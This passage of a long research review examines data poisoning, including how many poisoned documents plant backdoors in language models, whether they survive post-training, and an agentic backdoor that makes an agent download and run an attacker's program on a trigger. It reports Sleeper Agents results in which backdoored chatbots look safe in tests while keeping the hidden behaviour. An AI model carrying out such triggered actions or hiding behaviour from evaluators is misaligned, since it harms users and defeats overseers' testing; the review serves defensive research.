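The 99% figure can also mislead because poisoned documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss the others. A filter might catch 99% of poison on average by stopping 99 attacks completely and missing all 250 documents in the hundredth. That still leaves an average of 2.5 poisoned documents per attack, but they all come from one attacker.

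### A test of the disagreement

Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers must test defences against attackers who try to evade them. A test that could settle the dispute would therefore give the attackers a full description of the filter and time to practise against it. The attackers would choose a behaviour, reveal it only to a referee, and add a fixed number of documents to a large corpus. The defenders would then filter the corpus without knowing the behaviour or the trigger.

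The referee would train one model on the clean corpus, one on the poisoned corpus, and one on the poisoned corpus after filtering. The first shows how often the behaviour appears without an attack, and the second shows whether the attack works without filtering. The filter succeeds if the third model behaves like the first. The referee would also need to record how much clean text the filter removed, because a filter that discards nearly everything would stop most attacks.

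One round would prove little. If 20 attacks all failed against the filter, the true success rate could still be 14%, since a rate that high would produce 20 failures in a row about 5% of the time. The test would also have to include several kinds of attacker, from strangers who can only publish web pages to insiders who know the rest of the corpus.

None of the experiments above meets all of these conditions. Koh and colleagues tested informed attackers but only against linear classifiers, while Halloran and Bhatt tested language models but without informed attackers. If filters stopped informed strangers and failed only against insiders, that would support guarding the data when it is text from the web. If informed strangers also evaded the filters, a developer would need a learning method or an audit that works without first finding the poisoned examples.

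## How much poison an attack needs, and whether later training removes it

A filter that misses some poisoned documents may still leave too few for the attack to work. The number an attack needs depends on whether its success is determined by the poisoned share of the training data or by the count of poisoned documents. If the count matters, as it did for the nonsense phrase in the toy spam filter, a larger web crawl helps attackers because it gives them more places to plant poisoned documents. Post-training, which usually uses cleaner data, might still remove what the model learned from the poison.

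### Poison share and average error

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that depends on the share. A learner cannot be sure of keeping its error below ε unless the poison share β satisfies

β < ε / (1 + ε)

To keep the error below 5%, the share of poisoned examples must be below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. The proof assumes a very strong attacker, who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the honest examples and everything the learner has computed so far.

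The argument compares two situations that produce the same sample. Suppose a developer has 950 ordinary spam messages and 950 ordinary legitimate ones, and is unsure only about how to label prize notices and payment reminders. In the first situation, prize notices are spam and payment reminders are legitimate. The honest data includes 50 of each with the correct label, and the attacker adds 50 of each with the wrong one. In the second situation, the correct labels are swapped, and so are the attacker's. The developer receives the same 2,100 messages in both situations, and so can only guess which labels are correct. A wrong guess gives the filter a 5% error rate in both classes. The attacker supplied 100 of the 2,100 messages, or about 4.8%.

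Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the filter guessing. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any sample size, and proves that a learner needs more and more examples as the share gets close to it. If the share is Δ below the limit, the number of examples must be at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the set of available rules is. With a target error of 5%, the first term is 500 when the share is one percentage point below the limit, and 50,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

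*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that when labels are flipped at random, many learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy, provided the rate of flips stays clearly below one half. An attacker's errors are harder to overcome because they all push the model in the same direction, while random errors cancel out in a large sample.

Kearns and Li also show that, for the finite sets of rules they study, a rule that makes close to the fewest possible mistakes on a large enough sample will have an error below ε if the poison share is below ε/4. For example, the error will be below 5% if the poison share is below 1.25%.

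None of this protects against backdoors, because the limit concerns average error on honest cases. If the trigger occurs in one honest message in ten million, a filter that responds to it every time adds at most 0.00001 percentage points to the average error. Kearns and Li remark that a learner may in effect have "ignored" very unlikely examples, since they contribute so little error. But an attacker can put the trigger into any message they send, however rare it is in honest messages.

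### The lethal dose for a single case

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* deals with one case at a time, which is closer to a targeted attacker's goal. If the best learner needs n clean examples to predict a case accurately, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples in a sample of N. Beyond that number, an attacker who knows the honest distribution can make the prediction no better than a guess.

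Suppose a sample has N = 60,000 examples and a learner needs n of them to recognise a given case. Ignoring the constant, the learner would tolerate about N/n poisoned examples. That is about 3,000 for a digit that takes 20 examples to recognise, and about 30 for an unusual case that takes 2,000. Intuitively, if N/n examples are poisoned, a random set of n will contain about one poisoned example on average, and n examples were barely enough even without poison.

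The paper proves the conjecture for a few simple problems. In one, every input has its own label, unrelated to the others, so a learner can only memorise. With 10,000 possible inputs and a sample of a million, each input appears about 100 times. A learner needs on the order of 10,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a given input, so N/n is about 100. The attacker has to tamper with roughly that many examples to make the learner mislabel that input.

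If the conjecture is right, the amount of poison that the best possible defence can tolerate grows in direct proportion to the amount of clean data. Partition and vote can use a larger sample to train more models and so withstand more poison. Ordinary training fits a single model to all the data, and the conjecture doesn't guarantee that it comes anywhere near the limit, so its tolerance has to be measured.

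### 250 documents and 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, made the largest such measurement up to that time. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models with each number, which gave 72 models.

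The poison taught the models to produce random text after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives to an average token. An increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged.

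The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the corpus, an attacker would have needed more than 5,000 documents to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest.

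When a larger model trains on a larger corpus, the additional honest text might dilute the poison while the larger model might learn from fewer examples, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the text help to separate these effects because the model size stayed the same. According to charts Anthropic published, the 600-million-parameter models began to produce random text after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three corpora, so dilution made little difference over a fourfold range of corpus size. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models changed after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so larger models may learn the trigger slightly faster.

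The team also tested a second behaviour, because random text might be especially easy to teach. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had published from the halfway point, and added poison that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack again succeeded at similar rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

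The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch (the group of examples used for one update). Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack works only after a model has made a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. This is unlikely to help a developer much, because a real attacker's documents would rarely be packed so closely in a large corpus.

### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

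Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about five. They warn that small changes to the data could have led to a different formula.

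These numbers depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in the set, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the team lowered the rate. Fine-tuning at a lower rate therefore gives a developer some protection, though the model also learns more slowly from the honest examples.

The order of the examples also affected the success rate, which fell to nearly zero when the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and 100,000 clean examples followed. An attacker seldom controls the order, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the sample.

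### Effects that depend on the share

A near-constant count makes sense for a rare trigger, because honest text contains no examples of how to respond to it. Honest text should, however, dilute poison about familiar subjects, as it did for the word "invoice" in the toy spam filter. An attacker who wants a chatbot to describe one brand of printer as more reliable than another has to outweigh what the corpus already contains about those printers. Success then depends on the attacker's share of the text on that subject, which may be large even if their share of the corpus is tiny. General damage to a model should also depend on the share of poison, as it does in Kearns and Li's theorem, because every honest example counteracts the poison.

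The evidence from language models is mixed even for hidden behaviours. Contrary to Souly and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their fine-tuning attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the count. This may be because their poison had no fixed trigger phrase for the model to memorise, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly. The claim that a fixed number of documents is enough therefore has good support for simple behaviours tied to a rare trigger, but much less for other attacks.

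Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours in models that are small by current standards, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Anthropic adds that, in earlier work, backdoors that produce flawed code or get around safety training were harder to plant than those that produce random text.

### Whether post-training removes a backdoor

Most people use a language model only after post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does them little harm. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining text survives post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used unpoisoned data to turn each model into a chatbot, first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains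 a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

The team tried four attacks:

- A trigger that produced random text survived both stages, and worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its hidden instructions also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more than a well-known manual method did on clean models.
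- A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the model's answers, but they were often incoherent rather than harmful.
- Without any trigger, poisoned models showed a consistent bias towards false facts and towards products that the attacker wanted to promote.

The attack on beliefs used 100 million tokens on at most 100 comparisons, or at least a million tokens for each. That is probably far more than the honest text contained on most of those exact questions, so the experiment hardly tested whether honest text can dilute a false belief, and its result is only weak evidence against the argument about dilution.

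Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares of poisoned data only for the random-text attack. The attack survived post-training at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens, but not clearly at 0.0001%. They argue that an attacker could feasibly poison 0.1% of a corpus. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus, the attacker would control about 0.27% of the corpus. All the doubts about the Wikipedia estimate also apply to this figure.

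*Sleeper Agents*, an experiment from earlier in 2024, had more alarming results for safety training. Hubinger and colleagues trained chatbots to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which here meant provoking the bad behaviour and penalising it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

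That result is weaker evidence about strangers who publish web pages. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider would rarely have access to fine-tuning. But the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models, which were larger than any that Zhang and colleagues trained. So it is not very reassuring that the harmful-request trigger disappeared in small models.

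When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. In a related run, phrases that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor at first. Clean training soon corrected that but weakened the real trigger much more slowly, so for a while the backdoor was harder to find by accident.

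In their other test, later training weakened the backdoor much more. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to oppose it.

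Post-training may remove mainly the backdoors that conflict with what it teaches, which would explain much of why some backdoors survive it and others don't. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it counteracts a trigger that makes the model comply with them. It contains nothing about random text after a strange phrase, so it doesn't train the model against that behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* is an exception, because even training aimed at the bad behaviour sometimes failed to remove it there.

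### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent is a language model that can act, for instance by running commands on its user's computer, so a backdoor in an agent could do much more damage than random text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant one through pretraining text alone. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls.

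The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practised commands whose results a program could check.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff would type while working. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents, so the model had to generalise to them.

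The next table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The last column gives the share of single attempts that succeeded after the final stage. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Single attempts at the end (%) |
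|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Company name, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Company name, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare characters, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare characters, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare characters, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

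Clean supervised fine-tuning brought out the backdoor instead of removing it. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model rarely issues any command because it has not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent works. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have underestimated the danger. DPO changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning only slightly reduced some of the rates.

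Counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a single attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for the company name, where half of single attempts succeeded in the largest model. With the rare characters, only 1.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the successes were concentrated on particular requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, instead of the observed 10.5%.

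The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so neither the proportion nor the amount of poison can explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Results varied widely between runs, though. With the company name, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. With the rare characters, the 4-billion-parameter models ended between 3.8% and 20.0%, overlapping the range for the smaller models.

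The backdoor was also hard to notice. The team's clean models never issued the attacker's command, and the poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The results in the table all come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. Documents that showed example conversations were far less effective, with a final rate of 3.2% instead of 92.7% for the company name in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose may give the model a belief, which later training doesn't correct, while example conversations teach a habit of responding, which later conversations overwrite. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the idea that post-training leaves alone whatever it doesn't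 contradict.

### Lower rates and token counts

In this corpus, a share of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens in roughly half a million documents. The lower rates are more relevant to an attacker with limited means, but the evidence on them is thin because most of these settings had only one training run.

With the rare characters and the largest model, the final success rate in that single run was 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. A twentieth of the poison should not work better, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. The two lower rates are 8 and 14 successes in 1,000 test requests. The same requests without the trigger produced no successes, so a weak backdoor probably remained. With only 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after post-training was zero in every model they tried.

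That last result seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough, but the documents averaged about 1,680 tokens in the earlier experiment and about 200 in the later one. The next table compares the amounts in tokens.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Model size (parameters) | Poison share (%) | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Random text | 600 million | 0.0035 | 420,000 | Works after pretraining |
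| Souly and colleagues | Random text | 13 billion | 0.00016 | 420,000 | Works after pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random text | 600 million to 7 billion | 0.001 | 1 million | Survives post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, company name | 4 billion | 0.1 | 100 million | 92.7% after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, company name | 4 billion | 0.00005 | 50,000 | 0% after post-training |
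| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare characters | 4 billion | 0.0005 | 500,000 | 1.4% after post-training |

The 250 documents in the agent experiment contained about an eighth as many poisoned tokens as the 250 in the earlier experiment. The agent run with 2,500 documents is the fairer comparison, since it used 500,000 poisoned tokens and the earlier experiment used 420,000. The earlier attack reliably produced random text before post-training, while the agent attack produced a command on 1.4% of requests after post-training. The behaviour and the stage of training both differ, so the comparison can't show which made the agent attack weaker.

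Souly and colleagues say that they did not assess realistic post-training, and in their simulated version the backdoor largely disappeared. Their paper therefore does not support Hu and colleagues' statement that its backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The evidence that random-text backdoors survive later training comes from Zhang and colleagues.

The agent experiments also can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters for a harmful action. The team did one run at each of three model sizes, using 50,000 documents with the rare characters each time but varying the size of the corpus. From the smallest model to the largest, the poison share fell from 0.07% to 0.01%, and the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Neither the count, the share nor the size of the model would predict a peak in the middle, so chance differences between runs probably hid any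 effect they have.

In the largest model, the team tested the more dangerous trigger, the company name, with about half a million documents, which nearly always worked, and with 250, which never did. The number an attacker would need could lie anywhere in that two-thousandfold range.

### A test for frontier models

The gap between the two hypotheses' predictions widens as corpora grow. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. If the attack on agents depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, an attacker who wants to poison 0.1% of it has to place 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, half a million would still be enough, and perhaps fewer if larger models are easier to poison. Someone who can generate web pages automatically might manage half a million documents,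 but 50 million would be very hard to hide or pay for.

Experiments on models with at most 13 billion parameters can't distinguish between these. Zhang and colleagues endorse an idea, taken from earlier papers, that could. Developers would plant harmless backdoors at different rates in their own large pretraining runs, then measure which ones still work after all training is finished.

A developer would need at least two corpora to tell whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Suppose one corpus has 1 trillion tokens and the other 10 trillion, and the developer trains models of the same size on both. Trigger A appears in 2,500 documents in each corpus. Trigger B appears in 2,500 documents in the smaller corpus and 25,000 in the larger. If the number matters, A will work equally well in both models. If the share matters, A will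 be weaker in the model trained on the larger corpus, and B will work equally well in both. Training a larger model on the same two corpora would then show how model size affects the attack.

The developer should plant many triggers for each count, because results from one trigger in one run can be as erratic as those of the agent experiments. Planting hundreds of triggers in a single run takes much less compute than training hundreds of models, although anything peculiar to that run could affect them all. The planted behaviours should range from producing random text to running a harmless command, such as creating an empty file. Some should conflict with what post-training teaches and some should not, to test whether that conflict determines which behaviours survive.

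The measurements would have to be taken after each stage, including the extra training on high-quality text that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this phase affects poison. Only the companies that train frontier models can run such a test. They would have some reason to do so, because the planted triggers would also give them known backdoors for testing their detectors, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

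## Whether resisting poison costs generalisation

If 250 documents can plant a backdoor, one defence is to train a model that no 250 documents can influence. The main objection to hardening the learning method this way is that the model might never learn subjects that only a few documents in an honest sample cover. The objection also applies to filters, which can discard rare cases along with the poison. An audit avoids the problem because it leaves both the sample and the training unchanged.

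### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many kinds of data a model can't come close to the best possible accuracy without memorising single examples. He measures how far a model h has memorised example i of a sample S as

mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on S without example i)

The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If the model labels a picture correctly 90% of the time when the picture is in its sample and 20% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.7.

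Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of case. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. A few kinds are common, but the many rare kinds together make up a large part of the data. He assumes that a model can't do well on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it.

In a sample of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. Such an example may belong to a kind that makes up about 1/n of future cases, so learning it improves accuracy. It may also be a freak that will never recur. A single example doesn't show which it is, so a learner that ignores all of them loses the useful ones too. Feldman proves that

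error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once.

In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds, the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the sample also has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the sample, or 8,500 examples, are the only ones of their kind. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error, so fitting none of them adds about 8 percentage points. If the model guesses among ten classes, it gets a tenth of them right, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The best possible error is about 15%.

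The argument doesn't apply to common cases. If a mislabelled example has many others of its kind, a model can learn the correct label from those, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label can even do harm. Resisting poison may therefore reduce generalisation only slightly where honest examples are plentiful. The conflict arises among rare cases, where *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled and useful examples as statistically indistinguishable during training.

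Feldman also assumes that the label on a single example is more likely to be right than any other label. The smaller the difference in likelihood, the less a model loses by ignoring the example. If attackers supplied most of the unusual examples in a sample, memorising them would no longer be the best strategy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that memorising wrong patterns may reduce accuracy when there are many of them. Checking the data therefore makes learning methods that memorise safer to use.

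### How much real models depend on single examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. For each picture, they then compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. This avoided retraining without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

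About 32% of the pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is small, but the memorised set also contained outliers and mislabelled pictures that presumably contributed little or nothing to accuracy.

The team also found 1,641 pairs of one training picture and one test picture in which the networks had memorised the training picture and training on it raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those, only one training picture had an effect that large, so a defence that discarded it would have made the network less accurate on that test picture.

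Memorisation mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary little and have thousands of examples per class. This may partly explain why partition and vote did much better on digits than on photographs.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found a similar pattern in three language tasks, where removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

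### A rare disease under two defences

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 10,000 scans, 20 of which show a rare disease. The developer expects some of the scans to be poisoned and uses a trimmed loss that drops the 1% the model fits worst, or 100 scans.

Early in training, the model may have learned little about the disease except how common it is. For each of the 20 disease scans, it would then give the correct diagnosis a probability of 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. With the usual logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, each of these scans would have a loss of 6.2. The loss is only 0.1 for a scan that the model diagnoses correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.7 for one on which it is evenly split between the correct diagnosis and another. The program would therefore drop all 20 disease scans unless more than 80 others had higher losses.

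The program then fits the model again without the 20 scans. Their losses rise because the model no longer has any examples of the disease, so the program keeps them out of the sample. If the disease is equally rare among future patients, missing every case lowers average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which an ordinary test would hardly show.

An attacker who labelled 20 healthy scans as showing the disease would also produce 20 examples with high losses. The developer could wait until the model has fitted the whole sample before dropping anything, but by then the poisoned scans would have low losses too, and the program would keep them.

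Suppose the developer splits the sample among 100 models and takes a vote. At most 20 models can receive an example of the disease, and with random assignment the average is about 18. The other 80 or so have no examples of it, so a majority cannot learn it. The correct diagnosis could win only if those models split their votes among several wrong ones.

With ten models instead of 100, about nine would train on at least one case, but the certificate could then cover at most five poisoned examples. Keeping all the examples from one source in the same part limits an attacker to a single vote, but it would make the problem worse. If one specialist hospital had supplied all 20 scans, only one model would train on any of them.

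The same difficulty arises with methods other than voting. Suppose a model trained without the 20 scans misdiagnoses a patient who has the disease, and a certificate proves that no 20 added examples can change the diagnosis. The honest scans are also 20 added examples, so including them can't correct the mistake. But each certificate covers only one prediction, so a method could in principle resist many poisoned examples on common conditions and still be easy to influence on rare ones.

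Some developers of defences acknowledge that resisting poison can worsen generalisation. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes BaDLoss, which removes examples whose losses change unusually during training. The paper concedes that BaDLoss may be more likely to flag examples from small classes, because a model learns a class less steadily when it has little data on it.

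### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits the influence of every example, including the only examples of a rare case. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured how much accuracy small groups lose as a result. In a set of handwritten digits, they cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each.

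An ordinary network correctly identified 99% of the 2s and 97% of the 8s. A network trained with differential privacy identified 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s. With only 50 training images of the 8, the private network could not learn the digit at all at the privacy levels the team considered acceptable.

Capping the gradients without adding noise left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, and so did adding noise without the cap, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two. A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each of the other digits. The network gets the 8s badly wrong at first, so their gradients are large and the cap shrinks them a lot. The noise can then obscure the direction shared by two or three shrunken gradients more easily than the direction shared by 28.

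Experiments on faces, tweets and wildlife photographs gave similar results. A private model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. Group size wasn't the only factor, since the private wildlife model did well on reptiles even though it had relatively few pictures of them.

This is a large loss for very little guaranteed protection against poison. The digit experiment used a privacy parameter of 6.23, which allows a single poisoned record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^6.23, or about 500.

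Later work has recovered some of the lost accuracy. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) confirms that privacy widens the gaps between groups in ordinary training. But privacy narrowed the gaps on four of five datasets when training used group DRO, the method from the Waterbirds experiments. A plausible reason is that group DRO works well only when overfitting is limited, and the cap and the noise limit it.

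Giving small groups more weight also gives more influence to any poisoned examples in them. When Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the Waterbirds data, training drew each of the 56 rare images about 21 times as often as it otherwise would have. A poisoned image in that group would have been drawn just as often. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the standard privacy guarantee doesn't hold for examples with extra weight.

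*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports a larger recovery. Its models were pretrained without privacy on photographs of simple objects, then fine-tuned privately. They almost matched non-private models on several tasks, including two sets of chest X-rays that look nothing like the pretraining photographs. The gaps between subgroups were no wider than in non-private models. The paper suggests that private training does not inherently harm some subgroups more than others, at least when the private model is about as accurate as a good non-private one.

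Pretraining alone can't explain the recovery. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from pretrained networks in their face and wildlife experiments, and the small groups still lost more accuracy. The later models must also have benefited from better training methods.

### Where to set a cap on influence

Many robust methods limit how far an extreme example can move the model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) explains why this limit is hard to choose.

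They began by measuring the general damage that poison does to language models. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and inserted either random characters or answers that switched to French. They then measured how much the poison raised the models' perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poison share, the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

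The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and during training. Each comparison kept the amount of training text fixed, so the share and the count of poison rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

A fractional exponent is surprising, because in simple theory the damage grows with the square of the poisoned share, ε. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on clean data is θ², and the loss on poison is (θ − 1)². Training on the mixture minimises (1 − ε) × θ² + ε × (θ − 1)², which moves the best θ from 0 to ε and raises the clean loss from 0 to ε². Doubling the poison from 1% to 2% therefore quadruples the clean loss, from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The loss is still tiny because the clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small shift in θ does very little harm. Halder and colleagues prove that damage grows with the square of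 ε for smooth losses generally, as long as the unpoisoned model is at the exact minimum of the clean loss.

The rule can fail when the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. Halder and colleagues study a linear model in which the chance of a value above t is 1/t^q, and in which the training method caps each example's contribution at a limit τ. A low cap throws away what the model could learn from rare, extreme examples. A high cap keeps that information but also lets each poisoned example pull harder. When every parameter has plenty of data, the damage is roughly

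(A / τ^(q−1) + B × ε × τ)²

where A and B are constants. The first term comes from the lost information and the second from the poison.

With q = 2, both constants set to 1, and 1% of the sample poisoned, the best cap is 10, which gives damage of 0.04. A cap of either 2 or 50 gives damage of 0.27, nearly all of it from lost information at 2 and from poison at 50. If only 0.01% of the sample is poisoned, the best cap is 100 and the damage falls to 0.0004.

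Developers seldom know what share of the sample is poisoned, so they can easily choose the wrong cap. If a developer expects 0.01% poison and sets the cap at 100, but the true share is 1%, the damage is about 25 times as great as necessary. The opposite mistake increases the damage by the same factor.

The damage follows a different rule when each parameter has only a few relevant examples, as with rare cases. Most parameters then receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort the ones it reaches, because there are too few honest examples to dilute it as they would with plenty of data. The table shows how the damage depends on the poison share when q = 2 and the developer always chooses the best cap.

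| Case | Damage is proportional to | Effect of reducing the poison share by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss, no heavy tail | ε² | 10,000 times less damage |
| Heavy tail, plenty of data | ε | 100 times less damage |
| Heavy tail, little data | √ε | 10 times less damage |

Simulations of the linear model matched both heavy-tailed predictions. Halder and colleagues hypothesise that limited training time acts like a cap in language models, because the models learn some patterns too slowly to finish before training ends. They say that several of the hypothesis's assumptions remain untested, so the measured power law is compatible with their explanation but doesn't confirm it.

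### Ways to reduce the cost

People who favour robust learning reply that a developer can protect rare cases separately. In the hospital example, a doctor could check the 20 disease scans, and the developer could exempt them from trimming. The developer could also give all 20 to each of the 100 voting models. The certificate would still hold for the unchecked examples, since each one reaches only one model.

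Each model would then learn from about 100 ordinary scans and 20 disease scans. Disease scans would make up a sixth of each model's sample instead of 0.2%, so the developer would have to correct the model's estimate of how common the disease is. A poisoned scan that got past the doctor would reach all 100 models.

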